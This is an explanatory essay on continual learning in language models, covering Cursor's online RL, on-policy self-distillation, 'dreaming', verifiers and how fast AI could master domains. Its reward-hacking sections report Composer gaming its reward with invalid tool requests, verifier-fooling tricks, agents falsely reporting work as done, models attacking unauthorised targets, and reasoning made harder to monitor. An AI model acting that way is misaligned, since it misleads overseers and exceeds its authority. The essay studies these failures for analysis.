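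Notes need almost no memory, but Patel doubts that a model can build up new skills by writing them. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played. The comparison seems too pessimistic for many kinds of work, because a pretrained model is not a complete beginner. With notes alone, Chandra and colleagues' system solved most of the physics puzzles it had previously failed. *EnvACE* (2026) describes an agent that produces useful notes before it has any experience of the task. The agent rehearses in an imagined environment, criticises its own attempts, and summarises the lessons for its one real attempt. Notes probably work best when the model could already do the task if told what to watch out for.

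### What companies run today

#### Cursor Tab

The best-documented system that learns from its users is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, so every suggestion produces a clear signal with no extra work.

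The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Like GRPO, the method needs fresh attempts from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update.

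The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

#### Composer

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that software is easy to simulate for training but users are not, so real users provide feedback that a simulation would get wrong. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version before releasing it.

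In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains from a lot of data. Even one billion tokens is almost four times the number of words Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

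Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. The two examples only partly support this. Users' reactions did not correct either problem, and engineers had to change the reward both times.

#### Separate weights for companies and users

Tab and Composer each learn the same thing for all users. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but Patel wrote in August 2026 that no system had yet learned different things for different users in this way. He thinks one user's sessions provide too little data to train a better model.

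Some companies train their own models as separate projects. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, first tried light fine-tuning of existing models, which made them better at the target tasks but worse at others. The company now continues pretraining an open model on its own data, then trains it in several further stages.

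C3 AI's business software uses a proprietary system that does not appear in public training data. Access to information about the system was not enough to make models fluent with it. Models that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents with tools passed about 60%, but took around two minutes per response.

Suppliers now sell tools for this kind of work. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out computing power, announced a platform called Forge for companies that want to keep improving their own models. But training a company's model from time to time is very different from having it learn from each day's work. In late November, *AI needs to start learning on the job* (Zhang, 2026) still described today's models as static and unable to remember a worker's simplest preferences. Zhang runs an AI company, Boltzbit, and so has a commercial interest in the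 subject.

### On-policy self-distillation

Cursor needs so much data partly because a press of a key says very little about what was wrong with a suggestion. A written correction says much more, and a model can often use it immediately in context. On-policy self-distillation tries to move what the model learned in context into its weights:

1. The model collects useful information about a task, such as a user's correction, a worked example or the record of a long session.
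2. A copy of the model without this information, the student, attempts the task.
3. Another copy, the teacher, has the information in its context. It reads the student's attempt and calculates how probable it would have considered each token.
4. The training program compares the two copies' probabilities and shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's.
5. After many such updates, the student behaves more like the teacher without needing the information in its context.

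"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method relies on the fact that a model can sometimes judge text better than it can write it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The advantage of each token in the reply is

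ln(probability with the complaint in context ÷ probability without it)

The table uses made-up probabilities to show how this works.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.25 |

Training makes the comma much less likely, so the model learns to stop after "YES". GRPO gives the whole answer one score, so it would have penalised "YES" as much as the comma. The last row also shows a weakness that Patel mentions, which is that the teacher's feedback becomes less useful after the student's mistake, because the teacher then has to judge text that it would never have written. One remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

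The method needs no verifier and only one attempt per task, so it suits learning during deployment. But it depends on the model's judgement, and if the model draws the wrong lesson from a session, training will make that lesson permanent. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) explains that changing the information the teacher receives can change the direction of an update as well as its size.

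Cursor used the technique to train Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step hardly affects the final score. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools just before that step. It then trains the model, for that step only, to imitate without the reminder what it does with it. Cursor did this before releasing the model, so it shows that the technique works on a large model, but not that the model can learn during deployment.

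#### How much the model forgets

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model three skills in turn: using software tools, answering chemistry questions and answering medical questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the model's performance on each skill fell once it started learning the next, but with self-distillation it kept the earlier skills.

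Researchers suggest that self-distillation forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because the teacher's behaviour is already close to the student's. The teacher is the same model with a worked example in its context. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model's behaviour 1.26 nats from where it started (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), while the teacher was only 0.68 nats away. Like self-distillation, RL trains a model on its own attempts and forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and some researchers give a similar explanation for this.

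Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Some questions were directly about an article, and others, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the facts indirectly.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
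| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though it had no text.

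A larger study, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), found less favourable results after running self-distillation 1,200 times across two models and five tasks. Supervised fine-tuning usually gave the best results on the new task, but lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points. Most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. In two exceptions, tool use and chemistry with Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation also gave the best results on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues had used that model and those tasks, so their result seems sound but does not apply everywhere.

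Two of the tasks, one of which was arithmetic in base nine, contradicted what the student models had already learned. On these tasks, the models improved by about 8 points more when they trained on the teacher's attempts instead of their own. A student model's own attempts mostly repeat its old habits, so the teacher has little chance to demonstrate the new rule. A firm whose procedures contradict common practice may have the same problem.

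Zuin and colleagues also varied how quickly the teacher's weights follow the student's. Letting the teacher change somewhat usually helped, because it could build on what the student had learned. But when the teacher followed too quickly, errors fed back into training. At the fastest setting, one of the models scored no higher on any task than it had before training. The best setting depended on the task, which is a serious problem for a system that has to learn many unfamiliar tasks without an engineer tuning each one.

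| | Supervised fine-tuning | RL | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Good examples | A verifier | Information the model can already use in context |
| Attempts it learns from | Someone else's | Its own | Usually its own |
| Feedback | On every token | Usually one score per attempt | On every token |
| Forgetting | Often severe | Less | Usually less |

#### Learning from users' replies

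Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations, treating each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on one test of helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. When users changed the subject, the model gave its previous answer similar probabilities with and without the new message, so its weights barely changed.

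In another experiment, a model adapted to a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's taste reversed, the model adapted again.

This suggests that one user can provide enough data, at least for style. The model could already write short, casual answers, so it only had to learn which of its existing styles to use. It did about as well when its prompt included a description of the user. Another model played the user and judged the results, and real people are less consistent. Learning an unfamiliar accounting system from 50 exchanges would be a much harder test.

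A user could also train a model to misbehave. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards evasive or rule-breaking answers. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, an extra penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. This should limit how far any user can change the model's behaviour, but it also slows legitimate learning.

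#### From notes to weights

Self-distillation can also turn notes into lasting skills. In *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026), a model attempts problems, receives feedback from a verifier, and writes down strategies and lessons. A student without access to the notes is then trained to match a teacher that can read them, which gradually moves their content into the weights. A developer could inspect the notes before this happens, which would be much easier than finding a bad lesson in the weights afterwards.

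*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed a failure and edited the responsible weights itself, in a single conversation and without any training. In one version of the experiment, the model tested each edit on practice problems set aside for testing and could undo it. The edited model did significantly better on 490 problems it had not seen. Every session started from the original weights, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep improving by making one edit on top of another.

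### Dreaming

Self-distillation can extract more from a session, but it can't show what would have happened if the model had acted differently. Patel suggests that a model could learn this by "dreaming", or building practice environments from its recent work and training in them. A model that had spent a week handling an insurer's claims might build a copy of the claims software, invent similar customers, try different ways of handling their claims, and update its weights based on what worked. Patel calls the idea speculative. He imagines users choosing to have a model dream at the end of a long session. Today they can only have it write a summary.

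Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,570 recordings of people or agents using apps into 50 practice environments. The system works out how each app behaves from all its recordings, then writes an imitation of the app. It replays the recorded actions in the imitation and fixes the imitation wherever the results differ from the recordings. A model trained in these environments improved by 16.3 points on 100 tasks on real devices.

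When the system checked its work against real recordings, 94% of the improvement in simulation carried over to real devices, compared with 54.7% when it validated its own work without them. A dreaming model would therefore need to keep records of what really happened, to avoid practising in a simulation that doesn't match reality.

*MintAct* (2026) describes a similar process in which a program extracts common skills, such as filling in forms, from real recordings. A coding agent then builds environments and tasks for practising those skills. But the same language model judged success in both training and the project's tests, so the tests would miss any trick that fooled the judge. Leaked answers are also a risk. In one of Cursor's generated tasks, Composer 2.5 had to restore a deleted feature and found a partial description of the missing code in a leftover file.

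Other work uses "dreaming" to mean something simpler. In Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, the dreams are pieces of text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several new texts about it.
2. A program selects the most promising texts and a few random ones.
3. A separate copy of the model trains on each selected text.
4. The model receives a reward for a text if the copy that trained on it gets better at the task.

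In the full system, the model correctly answered 48.9% of questions about a passage without the passage in its context, compared with 35.7% without dreaming and 31.9% before any training. Rewriting clearly helped the model remember facts, as it did in pretraining, but remembering facts is very different from practising a job. The reward also required questions with known answers.

Imagined practice can also protect old skills. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent learned four small maze-like games in turn. While learning each new game, it regularly practiced the earlier ones inside its world model and imitated the best quarter of those imagined attempts. All three runs with this rehearsal kept all four skills, while none of the three runs that only replayed old experience kept all four. Rehearsal added about 15% to the computation, but this share grows with the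 number of skills. At the same rate, an agent with 100 skills would use roughly four or five times as much computation for rehearsal as for learning.

| Part of the process | Evidence so far | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Building environments from real work | 94% of gains carried over in *Trace2World* | Apps are easier to copy than customers or markets |
| Generating text to remember new facts | 48.9% correct with dreaming and 35.7% without | Facts from passages, not skills |
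| Rehearsing old skills | Three of three runs succeeded, against none of three | Four small games |
| A deployed model doing all this for one user | A proposal | |

### Whether longer context would be enough

Some people think AI systems won't need to update their weights during deployment. They argue that inefficient training is acceptable because one training run serves every copy of the model. The model then only needs to learn quickly within a session, and models are getting better at this. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of experience in its context.

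Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a worker would take in 2 million words, or about 2.6 million tokens. Llama 3 70B would need around 850 gigabytes of memory to store them, six times as much as its weights take up. That is expensive but possible, and newer designs can use less memory per token. Storing video would be much harder, because Patel puts an hour of it at about a million tokens. A video record of the same six months would take a billion tokens and some 330 terabytes.

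Training is another obstacle besides memory. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to use longer ones. Developers can train on longer sessions, but a months-long session gives very little feedback for the time it takes. Patel also argues that people generalise better because they compress experience into intuitions instead of keeping a full record.

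The experiment with disaster articles doesn't support that last argument, since the model with the right article in context did slightly better than the trained one even on indirect questions. But that model didn't have to find the article itself, and real work often requires finding and combining many documents. C3 AI's experience shows that looking things up can be a slow and unreliable substitute for knowing a system well. So context and notes are probably enough for facts, preferences and simple procedures, while weight updates are more useful for skills that a model needs constantly or that many users could share.

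Greenblatt thinks it very plausible that better continual learning will come from building on in-context learning. One way would be to let a model carry forward its internal numbers instead of readable text, but he warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

Patel's forecast for the end of 2027 combines context with weight updates. He imagines a model that works alongside someone for a week and keeps everything in context. If the person then gives it a thumbs up, the developer uses self-distillation, dreaming or some other method to move what it learned into the weights. But a thumbs up is a weak check on a week's work, because the model would carry any mistakes the person hadn't noticed into its next job.

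## Which domains allow generated practice

Lean can check every step of a proof, but nothing comparable can check a week of office work. Differences like this largely decide where a developer can replace scarce data with generated practice. It works best when five conditions hold:

1. A verifier can tell whether an attempt succeeded.
2. The developer can return to the same starting point and run many attempts at once.
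3. Results arrive quickly.
4. The practice tasks resemble the real work.
5. The model already succeeds some of the time.

If nothing checks success, a model may learn to produce work that only looks good. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game *Dominion* but isn't much good at playing it, because its training rewarded plausible advice rather than winning. This would be easy to fix because a program can referee *Dominion*, but there is no similar way to check advice about a marriage.

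If a task can't be reset, the developer can't compare different actions in the same situation. An agent that sends a supplier a rude email can't go back and try 15 other wordings.

Slow results limit how often a model can be updated. Composer's five-hour training cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If the reward depended on whether customers renewed an annual contract, and each update had to wait for that result, the model could be updated only once a year.

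When practice differs from the real work, only some of the skill carries over. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) describes a model that learned to schedule a heat-storage system in Tokyo. Its gains persisted on a much larger system in Kyushu. They carried over only partly to a battery with solar panels, where the model didn't leave enough room for free solar power. It also never learned to hedge against bad forecasts, because the verifier didn't reward hedging.

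If a model never solves a task, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. If it solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 16 attempts will contain no successes 99.8% of the time. Easier variants can help, as they did with integrals, but someone or something has to supply them.

### Checking is not enough

In August 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people pay too much attention to whether success can be checked and too little to whether attempts can be repeated. His main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Checking whether an online order went through is easy, yet progress in computer use had been much slower than in coding and maths.

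A developer can put the same unfinished program in a thousand identical containers and have a coding agent work on each one. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of websites, but Patel thought this still took too much labour to do at scale. He accepted that other factors also hold back agents' use of websites, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and how much context video takes up.

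A task can be easy to repeat but hard to check, such as writing a philosophy essay, or the reverse, such as making a live purchase.

Developers now build copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, uses 31 self-hosted websites, partly because live sites change their layouts and block bots. *UI-Mate* (2026) builds practice tasks automatically. Each task's verifier must score the starting state 0 and a known finished state 1, and a separate stage tests whether the verifier matches the instructions. Software makers can also help. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a maker of contract software to turn the kind of work its customers do into training tasks.

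#### Whether computer use still lags

The lag has mostly disappeared on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists an August score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 on an older test of desktop tasks. The human score on that test is 72.4%, according to gentic.news. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

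Using the screen is still expensive. The same models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code tools, at one-third to one-half the cost.

Long tasks are harder. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The table gives results that Steel, a company that maintains a leaderboard, has collected from developers and the test's creators.

| Model | Share of checkpoints passed | Tasks with every checkpoint passed |
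|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows come from different versions of the test and different settings, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how the models rank. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% of checkpoints passed on a subset of the test that works offline, but gives no figure for fully completed tasks.

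These scores are far below those in maths, where GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. They are closer to those in coding. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the best model scored 49.1% on a test of whether its code was good enough to merge into a real project. Fully completing 32% to 42% of long computer tasks is not clearly worse than that, though the two tests measure different things.

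The remaining lag also seems to have less to do with computers. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents in June could click and type well enough. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked, which are problems an agent would have with any long task.

Patel expected rapid progress once models could build good copies of software. The results are consistent with that but don't prove it, because AI companies rarely publish how much of a gain came from practice on copied websites and how much from better vision or longer training.

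### Lawsuits, elections and new companies

Patel's harder cases are winning a lawsuit, helping a candidate win an election, and building a company. Anyone can check the results, but each attempt needs judges, voters or customers outside the data centre and may take years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed.

Reruns matter because luck affects these outcomes so much. Suppose a new legal strategy raises the chance of winning a certain kind of case from 50% to 55%. A firm would need to try each strategy in about 1,600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. A developer could run 3,200 attempts at a coding task in a day, but a law firm might not see that many comparable cases in a century.

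Reed adds that for most such work the useful data doesn't exist yet. The internet has plenty of commentary on fundraising and diplomacy but few records of every step people took. He thinks simulation can't supply this data, because customers' preferences only become known when they respond to a real product. He concludes that better sample efficiency wouldn't help, since a learner can't learn anything without data.

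That last inference is too strong. An AI system could learn from its first customers, as the founder of a new kind of restaurant does, and a more sample-efficient system would need fewer of them. Reed's claim that this learning has to happen in the real world and will take time is easier to defend.

AI companies are betting that skills from broad practice on checkable tasks will carry over to other work, so that someone could give a model $100 million and ask it to build a rocket company. Patel doubts this, partly because of Dario Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel reasons that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a business.

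The remark is weak evidence about what kind of work a model can do, because it concerns only how much text the model can handle. That limit has also been rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also split a hard task into parts that are easier to practise. A model can try out arguments on a simulated judge, and a company can test two prices on its website within days. But doing well on every part may not be enough, because a lawyer who writes excellent motions can still go to trial with a case that should have been settled.

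### Transfer to work that is hard to check

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how much practice on checkable tasks helps with open-ended ones. They used the same RL algorithm to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, each for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. Only the prompts and the source of the reward differed between copies.

The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. The reward came from a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score the whole response. The two right-hand columns of the table show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a reference model.

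| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

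Maths practice with a verifier raised AlpacaEval scores by 45% as much as training on open-ended requests did, and Arena-Hard scores by 71% as much. More checkable practice didn't close the gap, as an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

In the other direction, training on open-ended requests with no known answers improved maths and coding about as much as training on maths did. The exception was the harder AIME problems, on which maths practice reached 14.3% and open-ended practice reached 11.7%.

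These results probably overstate how much skill transferred between domains. The model had only been pretrained, so any RL may have taught it to give clear, complete responses, which helps on every test. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge changed the size of the advantage but not the order, with maths practice scoring 8.9% on AlpacaEval and open-ended practice 21.9%. All the requests needed just one response, so the results don't show whether maths practice would help a model with a long task, such as running an election campaign for six months.

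Maths practice followed by open-ended practice may work best. It gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%, and scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard. But it scored only 48.8% on AlpacaEval, well below the 61.2% from open-ended practice alone.

### Model judges and scoring guides

The reward model in that experiment is one substitute for a verifier. It let the developer use requests without known answers, but it needed a large set of human preferences for training, which count as external data.

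A written scoring guide makes the standard explicit. For a legal brief, it might have ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the brief cites the most relevant decision and answers the other side's best argument. A judge model answers the questions, and the share of yes answers is the score. This gives partial credit and shows the developer where an attempt fell short. But the guide covers only what its writer thought of, so a brief could get a yes on all ten questions and still lose the case.

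*OSWorld 2.0* uses model judges cautiously. They supply 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. They answer yes-or-no checklists, and the developers accepted a checklist only after testing it on both correct results and similar-looking wrong ones.

Judge models do better when they can investigate. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a small judge model decides whether an agent finished a computer task, and can first ask another model to check things in the live software. It agreed with the reference verdicts 74.1% of the time without these checks and 82.0% of the time with up to two rounds of them. An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such checks. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points in the office tests, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

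Building a reliable judge still takes human work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes judges that score more than 2,800 intermediate goals in computer tasks, based on over 67,000 human annotations, or about 24 per goal.

Programs that grade tasks also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 attempts that existing benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the verifier had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. Automatic graders can also be too lenient. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions they accept on SWE-Bench, a software benchmark.

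In training, accepting bad work is usually a more serious mistake than rejecting good work. If a verifier rejects some good attempts at random, the model only needs more attempts to learn the same thing. But training reinforces any kind of bad attempt that the verifier reliably accepts, as with the reports that cited invented sources.

Tests of a program are often one-sided, because a program that fails them is wrong but one that passes may still be wrong. This may be why models can learn more from failed attempts than from successful ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO's gains from training with such tests did not carry over to other coding benchmarks, while methods that concentrated on the failed attempts kept clear gains there.

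### Reward hacking

Cursor's Composer, which learned to make invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, is a well-documented case of reward hacking.

Some invented scores show why this paid off. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and an attempt with an invalid request earns 0, because Cursor discarded it. With a chance of success p, an honest attempt earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

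which is below zero whenever p is less than 50%. On any task harder than that, an invalid request gets a better result than trying.

More training makes such a flaw worse. In a common simplified model of RL, training multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by

e^(k × score)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here k measures how hard the developer trains. Suppose a model starts with three ways of working:

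- Careful work makes up 49% of attempts and scores 0.8 on average, because the verifier sometimes rejects it.
- Careless work makes up 50% and scores 0.2.
- A trick that fools the verifier makes up 1% and always scores 1.

| Training strength (k) | Average score | Careful work | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 90% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 87% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 47% | 53% |
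| 40 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% |

At first, training mostly replaces careless work with careful work, so the model improves. Once little careless work is left, the model can score higher only by using the trick, so it uses the trick more often. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop training. People would have to inspect a sample of the work to notice that it was getting worse.

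Real training is more complicated, but R-Zero followed the same pattern. It uses majority vote as its verifier, and its maths score fell after the third round of self-play.

A better verifier moves the turning point further away. If the trick scored only 0.7, careful work would remain the better strategy however long training lasted. The verifier doesn't have to be perfect, but it must score good work at least as high as any trick the model can find. This standard is hard to meet because stronger models find more tricks.

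Models can also break rules in use when they can't finish a task properly. OpenAI ran models without their production safeguards on a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would attack anything beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Training can evidently reduce this behaviour. However, when OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which could make any remaining rule-breaking harder to catch.

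### Five domains compared

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all five conditions. A computer can check a formal proof of almost any length, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It is much harder to check whether a theorem is worth proving. Software is nearly as suitable, although it is hard to test whether code will be easy to maintain in three years.

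In laboratory biology, an instrument can often measure success, and a lab can run hundreds of small experiments side by side. But each experiment uses up materials, cells take days to grow, and simulations of living things leave a lot out. Models need much less time and material to practise analysing data than to practise running experiments.

Business strategy and philosophy are both poor candidates for generated practice, for nearly opposite reasons. A company's profits are easy to measure, but they arrive late and depend heavily on luck, and nobody can reset the market to try again. A model can write a thousand essays on free will in an afternoon, and these are real philosophy rather than a simulation of it, but it lacks a way to tell which is best. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about the premises. A judge model would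 reward the essays that its own training had led it to rate as persuasive.

The ratings below are rough judgements about the central work of each field.

| Domain | Success can be checked | Attempts can be reset and run in parallel | Results come quickly | Practice resembles the real work | The model sometimes succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
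| Software | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Yes |
| Laboratory biology | Often | Partly, at a cost | Days to months | Partly | On some tasks |
| Business strategy | Partly, because of luck | No | Months to years | Poorly | Hard to tell |
| Philosophy | Only the logic | Yes | Essays yes, verdicts no | Yes | Hard to tell |

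## How quickly AI systems could master safety-relevant domains

In some of the fields best suited to generated practice, a new skill could do serious harm. A program can quickly check whether an attack on software worked, then restore the software for another try. Biology experiments give slower feedback. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, often has no good way to check whether an attempt succeeded. AI systems may therefore master these fields at very different speeds.

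### How long adaptation takes

Suppose a developer has a general model that already succeeds occasionally in a new field. It spends B days building practice tasks and a verifier. It then goes through n rounds, each with T days of training and C days of checking the model on real cases. Finally, it spends R days on safety tests and other preparations for release. The total is

B + n × (T + C) + R

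Sample efficiency mainly affects n, the number of rounds, because the real-world checks supply external data. A system that learns more from each check needs fewer rounds.

The table applies this to two invented projects. In one, a model learns to find flaws in an unfamiliar kind of software. In the other, it learns to improve how a laboratory grows a delicate type of tissue.

| | Software flaws (days) | Tissue growth (days) |
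|---|---|---|
| Building tasks and a verifier (assumed) | 21 | 56 |
| Each training run (assumed) | 7 | 7 |
| Each real-world check (assumed) | 1 | 60 |
| Total before release, with three rounds (assumed) | 45 | 257 |
| Release (one real case) | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 87 | 299 |

The release figure comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's documents, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. It published the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April, but still did not make the model generally available. The other figures in the table are guesses, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the totals.

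The next table shows how the time before release would change if AI systems did the building and training ten times faster, or if a better learner needed one round instead of three.

| Change | Software flaws (days) | Tissue growth (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 257 |
| Building and training ten times faster | 7 | 188 |
| One round instead of three | 29 | 123 |
| Both | 4 | 66 |

Faster engineering shortens the software project by 84% but the tissue project by only 27%. Better sample efficiency helps the tissue project more, because each round it avoids saves two months of waiting. Running more experiments in parallel would make each round more informative, but the tissue would take just as long to grow.

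The time before release matters most for dangerous skills. A company can use a model internally before releasing it, and someone who steals the weights can skip the release tests. In the software example, the model would have the skill about six weeks before its public release.

The estimate leaves out two things that could greatly change it. A developer with enough staff and computing power can work on many fields at once, so adapting a model to 50 of them need not take 50 times as long as adapting it to one. But some fields have no adequate verifier, and a developer may be unable to build one however long it spends on the first step.

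### How much the need for engineering would slow AI down

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about how much poor sample efficiency would slow a takeoff.

Today's methods would need a research project, such as building a simulated restaurant, for each new job. Byrnes points out that these projects may be slow or expensive, or impossible without the right data. Copies of a brain-like learner could enter a new field without such a project and learn from the work itself, so the learner could spread through the economy much faster. Byrnes accepts that the difference would hardly matter if the projects were always quick, cheap and possible.

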